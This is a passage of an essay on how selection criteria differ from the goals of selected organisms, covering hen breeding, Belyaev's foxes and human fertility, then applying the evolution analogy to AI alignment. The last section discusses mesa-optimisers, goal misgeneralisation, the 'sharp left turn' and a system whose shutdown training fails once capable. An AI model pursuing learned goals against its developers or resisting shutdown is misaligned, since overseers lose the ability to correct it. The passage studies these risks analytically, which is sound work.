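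Selection could certainly increase cannibalism, because these beetles already ate some eggs and needed only to eat more. *Sublethal Exposure to Diatomaceous Earth Increases Net Fecundity of Flour Beetles* notes that biologists have known about egg-eating in flour beetles for over 80 years and that it helps to regulate their numbers. Selection for small colonies ruled out beetles that filled the flour with adults, but it didn't favour gentle ways of keeping adult numbers low over brutal ones.

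### Hens that share a cage

Hens in a shared cage often peck each other, sometimes to death. The hen that lays the most eggs in a cage may be productive in her own right, or she may lay more by bullying the others. A breeder who looks only at each hen's own egg count can't tell which.

Ellen, Rodenburg and colleagues (2014), in *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*, give a formula for the problem:

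total effect = A_D + (n − 1) × A_S

A_D is the effect of a hen's genes on her own record, A_S is their effect on the record of each cage-mate, and n is the number of hens in the cage. In an invented example, a bully's genes add 20 eggs a year to her own total and subtract 5 from the total of each of her eight cage-mates. Her total effect is 20 + 8 × (−5) = −20. She may have the best record in the cage, but breeding from her will tend to lower egg production.

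William Muir, an animal geneticist, and his colleagues bred quail for body weight at six weeks of age in groups of 16. When group members were unrelated, selecting the heaviest birds as parents slightly lowered body weight. Relatedness usually prevents this, for the reason Hamilton gave. A bird that bullies her sisters harms birds that carry many of her own genes, so her line gains less from the bullying. Ellen and colleagues report that a limited degree of relatedness is usually enough for individual selection to work as intended.

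In a separate experiment with laying hens, Muir put families together in nine-bird cages and kept or rejected each cage as a whole. Yearly mortality fell from 68% to 8.8% within a few generations. Muir also reported in 1996 that the average hen survived 348 days of the year instead of 169, and that eggs per hen rose from 91 to 237. The surviving hens laid on 68% of days instead of 52%, but most of the gain in eggs came from hens living longer.

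That experiment compared the selected hens with an unselected line, so it doesn't show how a line selected bird by bird would have done in the same cages. The quail are better evidence for that. But the hens do show how much depends on what the breeder measures. Eggs per hen and eggs per cage would be nearly the same measure if each bird lived alone, but in a crowded cage a hen can raise her own egg count by pecking her neighbours, which lowers the cage's total.

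### Traits that share genes

Selection can also change a trait that has no effect on the selection criterion. Many genes affect more than one trait, and genes that lie close together on a chromosome tend to pass to offspring together. In either case, selection on one trait will change the other.

The geneticist Russell Lande published the standard formula in 1979. It is the breeder's equation extended to several traits at once:

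Δz = Gβ

Here Δz is the change in the average of each trait over one generation. β is how strongly each trait affects fitness when the other traits stay the same. G contains the genetic variance of each trait and the genetic covariance of each pair, which measures how far the genes that raise one trait also raise the other. For two traits the formula becomes:

Δz₁ = G₁₁β₁ + G₁₂β₂

Δz₂ = G₁₂β₁ + G₂₂β₂

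Suppose a breeder selects foxes for tameness, measured in points, and ignores how far their tails curl, measured in degrees. Let the genetic variances be 0.4 for tameness and 40 for tail curl, and the genetic covariance between them be 2. The strength of selection is β₁ = 0.5 on tameness and β₂ = 0 on tail curl, because a curlier tail gives a fox no advantage of its own. Tameness then rises by 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 points per generation, and tail curl by 2 × 0.5 = 1 degree. If nothing else changes, tails will curl 30 degrees more after 30 generations.

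A trait can change in the opposite direction to the one selection favours. Suppose the covariance is −2, so that the genes for tameness make tails straighter, and curly tails now help a little, with β₂ = 0.01. The change in tail curl is then −2 × 0.5 + 40 × 0.01 = −0.6 degrees per generation. Tails become straighter because selection on tameness affects tail curl more than direct selection on curl does.

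### Belyaev's foxes

The best-known example of side effects comes from a Soviet fur farm, where the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness alone in 1959. His colleague Lyudmila Trut described the results in *American Scientist* in 1999. The researchers tested how each young fox reacted to a person who tried to feed and stroke it, and let only about 5% of the males and 20% of the females breed. By the tenth generation, 18% of the pups were in the tamest class, whose members whimper for attention and lick people as dogs do. By the twentieth, the figure was 35%.

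According to Fodor's essay, the foxes also developed floppy ears, short and curly tails, shorter legs, grey hairs and white patches, and their litter size and breeding season changed. Many other domestic animals have some of these traits. Trut suggested that selection for tameness changes the hormones and brain chemistry that also guide an animal's development, and so alters its body too. Fodor took the foxes as evidence against natural selection as the main cause of evolution. Daniel Dennett replied that they are a striking example of selection on one trait bringing others with it. Dennett's reading is the more natural one because Trut's explanation starts from selection for tameness.

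The side effects of breeding foxes for tameness are less dramatic than most retellings suggest. In Trut's figures, a white patch on the head occurred in 12.4% of the tame foxes, compared with 0.7% of foxes on the farm that nobody had bred for tameness. A curled tail occurred in 9.4% of the tame foxes and 0.8% of the others. Floppy ears, perhaps the most famous of these traits, occurred in almost the same share of both groups, 0.23% and 0.17%. These figures do not support the claim in *What Darwin Got Wrong* that such traits "invariably" accompany the ones breeders want.

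Kathryn Lord and colleagues went further in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (2020), tracing the foxes' ancestry to fur farms in eastern Canada, where people had bred foxes since the late nineteenth century. Photographs and records from decades before Belyaev's experiment show foxes with white patches, and some that were friendly to people. Belyaev therefore didn't start with wild animals, and at least some of the famous traits predated his experiment.

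This is a serious objection to the popular story, in which selection for tameness turned wild foxes into something like dogs from scratch, but a weaker one to the idea of a correlated response, which needs only existing variation. Even if some ancestors already had white patches, we still need to explain why the patches became about 17 times as common in the tame line as in the other farm foxes. Shared genes or drift could explain the difference, but with only one tame line, it is hard to tell these explanations apart.

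### When breeders get what they wanted

Selecting on one measure rules out variants that score badly on it. Which high-scoring variants a breeder ends up with depends on the available variation and on the other effects of the genes that raise the score. If the breeder would be happy with nearly all the available high-scoring variants, selection gives them what they wanted.

Selection often improves the chosen trait in farm animals. Ellen and colleagues cite growth rate in pigs and meat chickens and egg number in laying hens as traits that ordinary breeding has improved, although very fast growth has brought leg and heart problems in the chickens. Side effects don't always appear. *Genetic response and metabolic adaptation to partial-record selection for egg production* describes an Egyptian experiment in which researchers selected one line of hens for egg number and another for egg weight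 over four generations. Mortality averaged under 5% per generation and didn't differ significantly between the selected lines and an unselected one. That is reassuring about the hens' general health, though deaths from pecking can show up only if hens share a cage.

Breeders can also select directly on the behaviour they care about. Kjaer and colleagues counted how often hens pecked each other's feathers and bred from the birds that did it least. After three generations, feather pecking had dropped significantly. But collecting these counts means watching the hens for hours, which is much more work than recording eggs and deaths, and Ellen and colleagues consider it impractical for commercial breeding. The counts also miss inherited differences in how likely a hen is to be pecked.

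## Why do people not pursue inclusive fitness, and how far have they departed from it?

A frog that snaps at a raisin can't know any better, but anyone with an internet connection can find out what inclusive fitness is and work out roughly how to increase their own. Almost nobody tries to, though, and students who learn Hamilton's rule go on wanting much the same things as before. Most of them will use contraception at some point.

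### Two answers to the same question

In 1961 the biologist Ernst Mayr asked why a warbler at his summer place in New Hampshire had set off south on the night of 25 August. The shortening days had made the bird ready to migrate, and a mass of cold air had just arrived. Mayr called these proximate causes, because they act on the bird during its own life. An ultimate cause is the winter shortage of insects, which warblers eat. A warbler that stayed for the winter would starve, so birds that responded to short days by migrating left more descendants than birds that didn't.

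Both answers are true, and the warbler doesn't need to know either of them. The same goes for a person eating breakfast. The proximate causes are an empty stomach and the smell of toast, and the ultimate cause is that ancestors who got hungry left more descendants than any who didn't.

Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, complain that researchers often mistake the selection criterion for the animal's own aim, and they blame phrases such as "the goal of evolution". Some researchers did believe that people aim to maximize their inclusive fitness. Austin Hughes wrote in 1987 that people can read their social surroundings and work out, with reasonable certainty, "the behavioral strategy that will maximize inclusive fitness".

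Tooby and Cosmides reply that present benefits can't explain present behaviour, because past selection produced today's brains and selection acting now will affect later generations. A habit that raises someone's fitness today does so because today's world still resembles the past in the ways that matter. The anthropologist Donald Symons made the same point in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation* (1990), writing that to call a trait an adaptation is to make "a claim about the past".

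### Executing adaptations

Tooby and Cosmides (1992) wrote in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, "Individual organisms are best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers." On this view, an animal has many mechanisms, each of which responds to certain cues in a certain way. Its behaviour is whatever these mechanisms produce in its actual surroundings.

The cleaner fish *Labroides dimidiata* usually starts life as a female and turns into a male when it becomes the largest fish in its group. As Tooby and Cosmides point out, the adaptation is only a rule, "become male if you are the largest fish here", which a fish can follow just by comparing sizes, without working out which sex will bring it more offspring. A fish in an aquarium would presumably follow the rule too, even if its owner never let it breed.

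Taste is the usual example of people not pursuing fitness. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors*, if taste maximised fitness, someone with too many calories and too few vitamins would start to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers disgusting. This doesn't happen. In an essay on Read the Sequences, Eliezer Yudkowsky describes our taste buds as adapted to a world of near-starvation, where people ate apples and roast rabbit and nobody had chocolate.

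A system can both execute instructions and maximise something. A chess program does nothing except execute instructions, yet it is sensible to say that it tries to win. When circumstances change, a system that maximises behaves differently from one that only executes. A chess program that meets an unfamiliar opening will change its moves so that it still wins. Taste buds make no such adjustment to cheap chocolate and
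 respond to it as they would to any other sweet food.

### Why the wants are for other things

Selection could in principle have produced an animal that wants descendants and treats food and sex as means to that end. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes what such a squirrel would have to understand. It would need to know that winter is coming, that food will be scarce, and that it must eat to survive and survive to mate. Squirrels had to get through the winter long before any of them could understand this. An urge to bury nuts required no understanding, and squirrels with a slight urge survived slightly more often, so selection could strengthen the urge step by step. The urge is still not very effective, as the few studies suggest that squirrels lose more than 70% of the nuts they hide.

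Our ancestors, too, had to eat, mate and look after their young for many millions of years before any of them could reason about descendants, and Hamilton defined inclusive fitness only in 1964. Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain, thinks people make too much of that date. In the discussion below his essay *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, he describes an ancient Sumerian who lived for the success of his children and kin, and so wanted something very close to inclusive fitness without knowing any genetics. Cannell is probably right that people have been able to wish strongly for many descendants for thousands of years. But by the time anyone could form that wish, hunger, lust and parental love were already producing children, so the wish could spread only if it led people to have more children than those older wants did on their own.

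Feedback on fitness also comes too late to guide a choice. A child who bites into a berry knows within a second whether it is sweet. The effect of that choice on the number of the child's grandchildren will take fifty years to appear, mixed up with the effects of thousands of other choices. Tooby and Cosmides call fitness "intrinsically unobservable" at the moment of acting. A brain can therefore plan only towards things it can recognise along the way, such as food, a willing partner, a healthy baby or the respect of the group. Respect is on this list because, in a small band, a person with allies was more likely to get help, a share of the meat and a mate, and could tell within days whether their standing had risen or fallen.

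Tooby and Cosmides go further and argue that no mechanism could maximise fitness in every environment, because any mechanism has to rely on cues whose meaning depends on the environment. Their example is incest avoidance. For most of human history, a child who grew up in the same household as you was probably your brother or sister, so losing sexual interest in childhood companions was a good way to avoid inbreeding. On an Israeli kibbutz, where children from different families grew up together, the same rule makes people lose interest in partners with whom they could safely have children. The rule also fails to prevent attraction between siblings who grew up apart.

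This argument rules out a perfect maximiser, but people could pursue fitness without maximising it perfectly. A person who can read a genealogy or take a DNA test doesn't have to rely on childhood companionship as a cue to kinship. The anthropologist Paul Turke, following the biologist Richard Alexander, had suggested that conscious planning lets people pursue fitness quite well even in new surroundings. Tooby and Cosmides answer that planning needs goals, and that people's goals come from the old cues. A very good planner who wants chocolate, for example, will just get more chocolate. This argument is better than the first because it doesn't depend on planning being weak.

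### Sweetness and nourishment

Following a proxy also tends to take little energy. Suppose an animal that likes sweetness comes across 100 sweet foods in a month and eats them all, and 95 of them are nourishing. A rival whose brain tracks nourishment itself could replace the other 5 with something better and get at most 100 nourishing meals, but it has to feed whatever extra brain tissue that ability requires. If the tissue uses as much energy as 6 meals provide, the rival is left with at most 94 and does worse than the first animal.

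The outcome depends on how many meals the extra ability uses up. If it used up only 2, the rival would be ahead by 98 to 95, and a 3% advantage is plenty for selection to work on over many generations. Nobody knows how many a sense of nourishment would really use up. Evolution would also have to be able to produce such a sense. A liking for sugar needs only a connection between the tongue and a reward system that the brain already has. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that the genes would have to supply the concept of nutrition before they could connect the same reward system to it.

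Now suppose that people learn to make sweets, and only 40 of every 100 sweet foods are nourishing. The sweetness-seeker still eats all 100 and gets 40 nourishing meals, while the rival still loses 6 meals and ends up with 94. Selection now strongly favours the rival, but only if such a rival exists, and even then the change takes time. Suppose that one individual in a million has the new brain and that the number of offspring is proportional to the number of nourishing meals. The new type then gains on the old by a factor of 94/40 = 2.35 in each generation and needs about 16 generations to make up half the population. For humans that is about 400 years, and mass-produced chocolate has existed for only about six generations. Real selection against a sweet tooth is also far weaker than this, because people who eat too much sugar mostly fall ill after they have had their children.

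Real appetites are more complex than the sweetness-seeker's. People feel full, dislike bitter things and avoid foods that once made them sick, and some eat less sugar because of what they have read about it. But most of these corrections are also proxies.

Tooby and Cosmides list many modern products that supply a cue without what it used to indicate. Saccharine tastes of sugar but contains no nourishment. Erotic magazines show potential partners who aren't there. Narcotics produce a feeling that people once got only by doing something useful, and television shows people who seem to matter to the viewer's social life but don't know the viewer. In each case the desire is as strong as ever, but satisfying it no longer does much for fitness.

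### How many children people have

All this predicts that modern people will miss many chances to increase their fitness. The most obvious measure is the number of children they have. The United Nations put world fertility in 2024 at about 2.3 children per woman, compared with 3.3 in 1990 and about five in the 1960s. A population needs about 2.1 to keep its size without migration, and more than half of all countries are now below that. South Korea's rate fell to 0.72 in 2023. Liu and Lummaa (2013) describe fertility as usually falling from more than four children per woman to around two, and note that the decline in African countries began only about three decades before they wrote.

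More people are also having no children. In Japan, the share of men who were childless rose from 14.3% among those born in 1943–1947 to 39.9% among those born in 1971–1975, according to *Salaries, degrees, and babies*, which draws on national surveys. Among women, it rose from 11.6% to 27.6%.

Much of the decline is deliberate. The World Health Organization counted about 874 million women using modern contraception in 2021, out of 1.9 billion of reproductive age. Poverty doesn't seem to be the main reason. In 1986 Daniel Vining observed that high-status families in modern societies don't turn their extra resources into extra children, and Liu and Lummaa credit him with drawing biologists' attention to this. Later work complicates his finding. For example, Daniel Nettle and Thomas Pollet found in 2008 that among British men born in 1958, richer men had more children, mostly because fewer of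 them were childless. But even rich men have far fewer children than they could support.

Tooby and Cosmides report that the Hutterites, a religious community in North America, averaged more than ten children per family. If 1% of a population had ten surviving children per couple, everyone else had two, and all the children did as their parents had done, the large families would make up over half the population after three generations. In practice, the children don't all do as their parents did, and Hutterite families have become much smaller since researchers first counted them. But Tooby and Cosmides are interested in how little anyone else cared. People who hear that a community has found a reliable way to have ten healthy children don't hurry to copy it, though they surely would if they wanted to maximise their fitness.

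Sperm donation takes even less effort. A commenter on Kaj Sotala's essay *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* notes that serial donors have had hundreds of children. He thinks most men reading his comment could multiply their fitness a hundredfold with less effort than they have put into some video games. The opportunity is more limited than he suggests. British clinics may use one donor's sperm to create at most ten families, and when Allan Pacey and colleagues followed about 11,700 men who had applied to a large sperm bank in Denmark and the United States, fewer than 4% became donors. But more than half of the applicants dropped out by choice. Even within the British limit, a man with two children of his own who helped ten families have two each would have 22 children instead of 2, and other people would bring up the additional 20.

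A few men do try to father as many children as they can by donating sperm. In 2023 a Dutch court ordered Jonathan Meijer, who had fathered at least 550 children, to stop donating. His fame suggests that such a desire is unusual.

### Fewer children, richer grandchildren

Having few children doesn't necessarily reduce fitness. Parents with two children can give more to each than parents with six, and if those two do well enough, the parents may end up with more grandchildren. *When fecundity does not equal fitness* finds evidence of this sort of trade-off in church registers from eighteenth- and nineteenth-century Finland, which had to include every birth and death in the parish. Where many children die young, the mother with the most births may not have the most grandchildren.

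Some researchers have proposed that small modern families work in the same way. In the version the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine (LSHTM) describes, parents who have few children make them richer, the richer children eventually have more children of their own, and the family has more descendants in the long run. *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I* notes that many early studies examined whether low fertility could eventually increase fitness, and didn't look at what people actually did.

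*Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness* (Goodman, Koupil and Lawson, 2012) tested the idea on about 14,000 Swedes born between 1915 and 1929 and on their descendants. As the first half of the theory predicted, people who had fewer children had more successful descendants. The advantage lasted for up to four generations and was greatest in families that were already well off. *Sibling Configuration Predicts Individual and Descendant Socioeconomic Success* (Lawson, Makoli and Goodman, 2013) similarly reports that people who grow up with many siblings tend to do worse at school and earn less as adults.

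The second half of the theory failed, because the richer descendants didn't have more children. A couple with four children has eight grandchildren if each child has two. A couple with two children can match that only if each child has four. Goodman and colleagues found no sign that smaller families caught up this way, and people who had few children ended up with fewer descendants.

This is good evidence against the theory, though it comes from one prosperous country in a peaceful century. Some theorists think that wealth helps a family line mainly in rare disasters, when poor families die out and rich ones survive, and data from four Swedish generations that faced no such disaster couldn't show this. But the results fit much more easily with the explanation that people share their ancestors' desire for their children to do well, and that in a modern economy this desire leads them to have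 fewer children. *Small family size increases the wealth of descendants but reduces evolutionary success* (Royal Society, 2012) reports both results.

Turke and the anthropologist Patricia Draper suggested another way an old mechanism might go wrong. A woman in the ancestral environment could judge whether she could support another baby by how many relatives were around to help. A prosperous woman who lives far from her family may therefore feel that she lacks the resources for more children, and stop at one or two. Tooby and Cosmides thought the idea promising, but it was only a hypothesis.

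### Is selection making people want more children?

Selection is still at work if genes partly explain why some people have more children than others, and twin studies suggest that they do. Hans-Peter Kohler, Joseph Rodgers and Kaare Christensen studied Danish twins in the 1990s and found that genes influenced how many children people had, though the strength of this influence varied between the sexes and between generations. They thought genes might matter more when couples are freer to choose the size of their families.

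The breeder's equation, R = h²S, shows roughly how fast selection can change fertility. Take ten women, of whom two have no children, one has one, four have two, two have three and one has five. They have 20 children, an average of 2. But the average child comes from a family of 3, because large families contribute more children. The selection differential, S, is therefore 3 − 2 = 1. With a heritability, h², of 0.2, fertility will rise by 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 children per woman in the next generation if nothing else changes.

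Jason Collins and Lionel Page built this effect into population forecasts in 2019. The United Nations had assumed that fertility in rich countries would settle near a constant level. In Collins and Page's model, fertility rises again because people from large families partly inherit the tendency to have many children and make up a growing share of the population. Their forecast of world population is therefore higher than the United Nations forecast.

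Other things do change, however, and much faster than this. World fertility has fallen by more than two and a half children per woman since the 1960s, or about one child per generation, which is five times the rise in the example. One participant in the discussion of Cannell's essay *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* expects culture to keep outpacing genes, and communities with large families to keep losing members to the world around them.

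It is also unclear which traits selection would favour. It might favour a stronger wish for children, but another participant in the same discussion mentions that men who tend to forget condoms also have more children. A twin study that counts children can't separate a longing for babies from carelessness, early marriage or a dislike of school. Selection may well be strengthening the wish for children, but so far this is a reasonable guess from the heritability figures, and no one has observed it.

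### Does a population of eight billion count as success?

Cannell considers humans an evolutionary success. He writes that if a typical great ape species scores 1 for the number of copies of its genes, humans score more than 10,000. That figure is about right, since there are about eight billion people and probably fewer than 300,000 chimpanzees. But the comparison slightly overstates human success, because people have reduced the number of chimpanzees by hunting them and cutting down their forests.

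Cannell argues that a collection of wants that usually lead to children is the best design for the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts and could never calculate the genetic consequences of every choice. He thinks critics who conclude that something went wrong because people don't think about fitness are judging the design by its details and ignoring its results. He also doesn't think it matters that many individuals leave no descendants, because most individuals fail to reproduce in many successful species, and selection requires some to fail if others are to spread.

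For Cannell, real failure would mean a species that became so clever it stopped reproducing and died out. If this were common, we might expect to find the ruins of cities built by intelligent dinosaurs or elephants, but we haven't found any. He grants that this evidence is flawed because we wouldn't be here to look for ruins if our own ancestors had failed. A commenter adds that the absence of ruins may show only that intelligence is rare, in which case humans are the only example so far and we don't yet know the outcome.

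A more basic objection is that selection favours genes that become more common relative to their alternatives, whether or not the population grows. The pseudonymous writer TekhneMakre makes this objection in the discussion and again in a dialogue with Cannell, *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023). A gene can spread to everyone while the species dwindles, as with the fruit bushes that evolved trunks. And if everyone on Earth had twice as many children, the population would double but gene frequencies would stay the same. Cannell replies that species also compete, and that humans have done well by any sensible measure. But most selection takes place between individuals within a species, where TekhneMakre's criterion is the standard one.

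Tooby and Cosmides (1990) accept that growth from about five million people to five billion in ten thousand years is an enormous reproductive success. That growth requires slightly more than two surviving children per couple in an average generation, and they attribute nearly all of it to better food production, public health and medicine. Because a few such improvements can have so large an effect, population growth is very weak evidence that any particular desire still serves fitness. If vaccines save half of all children, the population will grow even if people's tastes in food, partners and entertainment have all stopped serving their fitness.

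### What people would give up for more descendants

Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that works on the dangers of advanced AI, focuses on what people are trying to do. He claims that they regularly trade fitness off against other things and would refuse to give those things up for its sake, though he doesn't deny that they love their children. Our ancestors ate and had sex because they were hungry and it felt good, and they couldn't have understood the connection with genes. We can understand it, but Soares observes, in a passage that opens the dialogue *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, that we invented condoms instead of starting to eat and mate for the sake of our genes.

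Soares tests the idea by asking whether you would accept two imaginary offers. The first would replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a calculation that does the same job better, for example by leading you to settle in safe places with plenty of food. In the second, you would die now and your atoms would go into a machine that spreads your genes as effectively as possible. For anyone who really wanted to maximise their inclusive fitness, this would be about the best offer imaginable, but most people find it horrible. Parents whose children somehow swapped their DNA for silicon would also presumably go on loving them, although none of the parents' genes would be left.

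These offers are far-fetched, and people are poor at predicting what they would do in strange situations. But their ordinary behaviour also suggests that they do not pursue inclusive fitness. TekhneMakre points out that few men are interested in donating sperm, and that many couples who could easily bring up another child avoid conceiving one. He also says he would be revolted by a humanity made up of copies of himself, and imagines that others would be too.

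Cannell answers that some people do strive for fitness. He mentions old noble families obsessed with their bloodlines, and men who donate sperm for little or no payment. Some have even committed crimes to father more children. TekhneMakre accepts the most extreme donors as real examples but thinks there are very few of them. Even Elon Musk, whom Cannell cites for his many children, could have had far more if that had been his aim.

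Soares and TekhneMakre have the stronger argument here. Whether people pursue inclusive fitness is a question about their motives, and population size is at best indirect evidence of those. TekhneMakre adds that technology gives people power to do what they want, and that more descendants have so far been a by-product. What people want becomes clearer once they are rich enough to choose, and people in rich countries have chosen small families. During the dialogue, TekhneMakre comes to think it makes little sense to call humans "misaligned with evolution", since evolution doesn't plan and has no aims to depart from. His main claim still holds, because a selection criterion can differ from a motive whether or not anybody chose the criterion.

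### Old drives in a new environment

In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, Sotala agrees that people don't aim at fitness but thinks the usual account of a sudden break is wrong. In that account, selection gave people a desire for sex, which led to babies until contraception let people have sex without having them. Sotala argues that a desire for sex was never enough, because a human baby dies unless somebody looks after it for years. People must therefore also have wanted to have children and to care for them, and they still do.

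People have also always limited their families. Sotala takes his evidence from David Lancy's survey *The Anthropology of Childhood*. The Ache, foragers in the forests of Paraguay, killed about a fifth of their children. The Tapirapé of central Brazil allowed three children per family. Researchers recorded 141 births among the Ayoreo of Bolivia, and 54 of them ended in infanticide. Foragers have to carry small children from camp to camp and feed them into their teens. Farmers, who can put their children to work early, have larger families.

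Sotala concludes that selection gave people a rule like the cleaner fish's, but far more complicated. People weigh children against other things they want, and the weights depend on circumstances. He mentions the economist Robin Hanson's suggestion that wealth is making modern people more like foragers again. If that is right, the old mechanism still works and produces small families under these conditions.

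The commenter who brought up sperm donors objects that infanticide is a terrible substitute for contraception. A woman who kills a newborn has already gone through nine months of pregnancy and the danger of giving birth, so contraception makes it much easier to avoid having children. Another commenter doubts that foragers had fewer children than they needed to replace themselves. If they had done so for long, they would have died out. Both objections are sound. The Ache were choosing which children they could keep alive, a choice that a couple in Seoul with one child and two salaries doesn't face.

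Sotala also cites a 2022 study in which 22% of respondents neither had children nor wanted any, and takes the other 78% as a sign that the wish for children is still strong. Some of that 78% may be undecided or have children they never planned. But the wish hasn't disappeared, and most people who have children put enormous effort into raising them.

Sotala and his critics disagree less than it first seems. He accepts that a drive will keep operating after its consequences have changed, and that its original usefulness does not correct it. He rejects the stronger claim that human behaviour has changed beyond recognition. One critic cites the eradication of smallpox to show that an old drive can lead to entirely new behaviour. Nobody in the Stone Age eradicated a disease, but people feared death and cared about each other, and once they understood viruses, those feelings led to vaccination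 campaigns on every continent. Sotala answers that if you told a Stone Age audience about people who had found a magic that ends a disease for ever, they would immediately understand why anyone would want it, and might cheer.

Cannell measures the size of the population, Soares what people want, and Sotala how old drives work in new conditions, so all three can look at the same figures and keep their views. If better harvests doubled the population, Cannell's score would double, but nobody would want descendants any more than before. If South Korea's birth rate halved again because flats became more expensive, the drives Sotala describes could be as strong as ever. A pill that made people long for as many descendants as possible would change the motives Soares discusses almost immediately, but it would add nobody to the population for at least nine months.

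## What do these cases prove about a trained system's goals?

Cannell, Soares and Sotala argue about human fertility mainly because of what it might imply for AI. Loss and reward determine which changes to a model's weights stay, much as inclusive fitness determined which human genes spread. People ended up with goals other than inclusive fitness, so perhaps a trained model will end up with goals other than low loss or high reward. But even if training and evolution are very similar, it's easy to infer too much from the human case.

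### How the argument developed

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, gave the argument a technical form. They call a system an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. Gradient descent is an optimiser because it searches for good weights. The model it produces may be more like the bottle cap, as image classifiers generally are, or it may be an optimiser itself. In that case, the base objective is the criterion training selects for, and the mesa-objective is the one the model uses to choose between its own plans. The programmers write only the base objective, and the model ends up with whatever mesa-objective happened to perform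 well in training.

Hubinger and colleagues use evolution as their example from outside computing. Plants follow fixed responses, but people also plan, and their plans serve objectives other than fitness, so when people do something new, they can do very badly by the standard of fitness. In a footnote, they warn that the comparison won't survive close scrutiny. They offer it as "an evocative analogy" and, to some extent, a proof that such a thing can exist, and they give more careful arguments later in the paper.

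They also describe an imaginary agent that learns to find its way through mazes in which every door is red. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. It might learn to head for doors or to head for red things, and either goal would earn a perfect score. If the agent is then put in mazes with blue doors and other red objects, the two goals lead to different places. An agent that heads for red things still navigates well, but to the wrong destination. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system in a new situation competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training.

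Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem*, relies on evolution much more heavily. He expects some AI system eventually to master fields such as physics and bioengineering without being trained specifically for its most impressive feats, just as people reached the Moon without generations of selection for rocket engineering. He calls this the "sharp left turn" and predicts that the system's good behaviour won't carry over along with its abilities. He imagines a company that trains its systems to accept being switched off and to answer moral questions correctly. The company finds this easy, but the shutdown training fails once a system becomes generally capable.

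Yudkowsky discusses timing in item 15 of *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect disaster on the website of Soares's institute, MIRI. He writes that people still served fitness when they first took up farming, and that many of the conditions keeping human wants in line with fitness broke down together later, when contraception and much other technology arrived in one fast burst. His remark that even very hard training on an exact loss function doesn't by itself make an AI pursue it comes from item 16. He adds there that this is what happened in "the only case we know about", and that he sees deep theoretical reasons to expect it again.

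### The argument in steps

Put together, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Natural selection kept or dropped human genes according to inclusive fitness.
2. The people it produced don't pursue inclusive fitness. They pursue things that went along with it in the past.
3. So selecting on a measure doesn't guarantee a system that pursues that measure.
4. Training keeps or drops changes to a model's weights according to loss or reward.
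5. Training resembles natural selection in whatever respects made people turn out as they did.
6. So a trained model will probably have a learned goal that differs from its selection criterion.
7. A very capable model will meet situations in which its learned goal and the criterion call for different actions, and it will still be competent there.
8. So it will probably do things its developers don't want, and do them well.

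Sotala objects to step 1 because he thinks selection acts on particular traits and fitness only measures how strongly it does so. Examples such as contraception and sperm banks are good evidence for step 2. Step 3 follows from the first two, but it is only the claim that there is no guarantee. The word "probably" first appears in step 6, which depends on step 5.

Yudkowsky supports step 7 by observing that developers can train a system only where its mistakes don't kill them, so its good behaviour needs to carry over from safe situations to dangerous ones. Becoming much more intelligent would itself put the system in a new situation, because it would have options it never had before.

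Step 8 follows only if the objective a model learns in place of its loss function is a bad one, and steps 1 to 7 don't show that. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish inner alignment, the match between a model's objective and its loss function, from outer alignment, the match between the loss function and what the developers want. A model whose objective differs from its loss function can still give its developers what they want, just as a teacher who chooses a student by exam score usually gets one who is good at algebra in general. Few developers would even want a chatbot whose goal was to maximise the logarithms of word probabilities.

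People use the human case as a counterexample, as a forecast and as an illustration, and they often switch between these uses without noticing. *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* opens with a summary of the argument, which concludes that alignment doesn't happen "by default". This could mean that success isn't automatic (step 3) or that failure is the normal result (step 6). The second claim needs much more evidence.

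### A counterexample needs only one case

Human evolution is a counterexample to the claim that selecting on any measure produces a system that pursues it. Selection on inclusive fitness produced people, and people don't pursue inclusive fitness. This holds however little a brain resembles an artificial neural network, because the claim covers every kind of selection.

These cases refute the claim that a system always ends up wanting what it was selected for, but they don't show that it never does, or even that it usually doesn't. One participant in the discussion of Cannell's essay thinks everyone agrees that a system trained on X won't necessarily want X, and that almost nobody believes it can't possibly want X. Evolution provides a counterexample to the second claim as well, since at least one person presumably knows what inclusive fitness is and wants to maximise it. In the participant's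 view, people disagree about how probable a catastrophic failure would be if developers took no special precautions. The participant declines to give a number without knowing more about the learning algorithm, and doesn't consider human evolution a useful source for one.

The counterexample counts against fears as well as hopes about trained models, because people reach both by inferring a goal from what training selects for. Some people hope that a model rewarded only for honest, helpful behaviour will come to value honesty and helpfulness. Others fear that any model trained on reward will become a reward-seeker, which prefers getting reward to doing the task when the two conflict.

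Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, uses the human case to argue against the fear that trained agents will pursue reward itself. He defines a reward optimiser by its choices. For example, it would choose the reward without the pizza over the pizza without the reward. A standard textbook describes reinforcement learning as learning how to maximise a numerical reward signal, and Turner thinks such descriptions have misled many people, including experts, about what a trained agent will pursue. To the objection that training selects for agents that collect a lot of reward, he replies that evolution selected for inclusive fitness and didn't produce people who pursue it, so we can't infer that agents selected for reward will pursue reward. This refutes the inference, but reward-seekers might still arise for some other reason, as Turner acknowledges.

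Some mathematical theorems guarantee that certain learning algorithms will find the behaviour that earns the most reward. Turner points out that they assume conditions that don't hold in the real world, such as an agent that explores everything. A real agent that tried every possible action would soon destroy itself. If the theorems applied to people, anyone who would find a drug extremely rewarding would eventually take it, even if they had to cross the world to get it. The theorems also describe only behaviour, and an agent could behave optimally for many different reasons.

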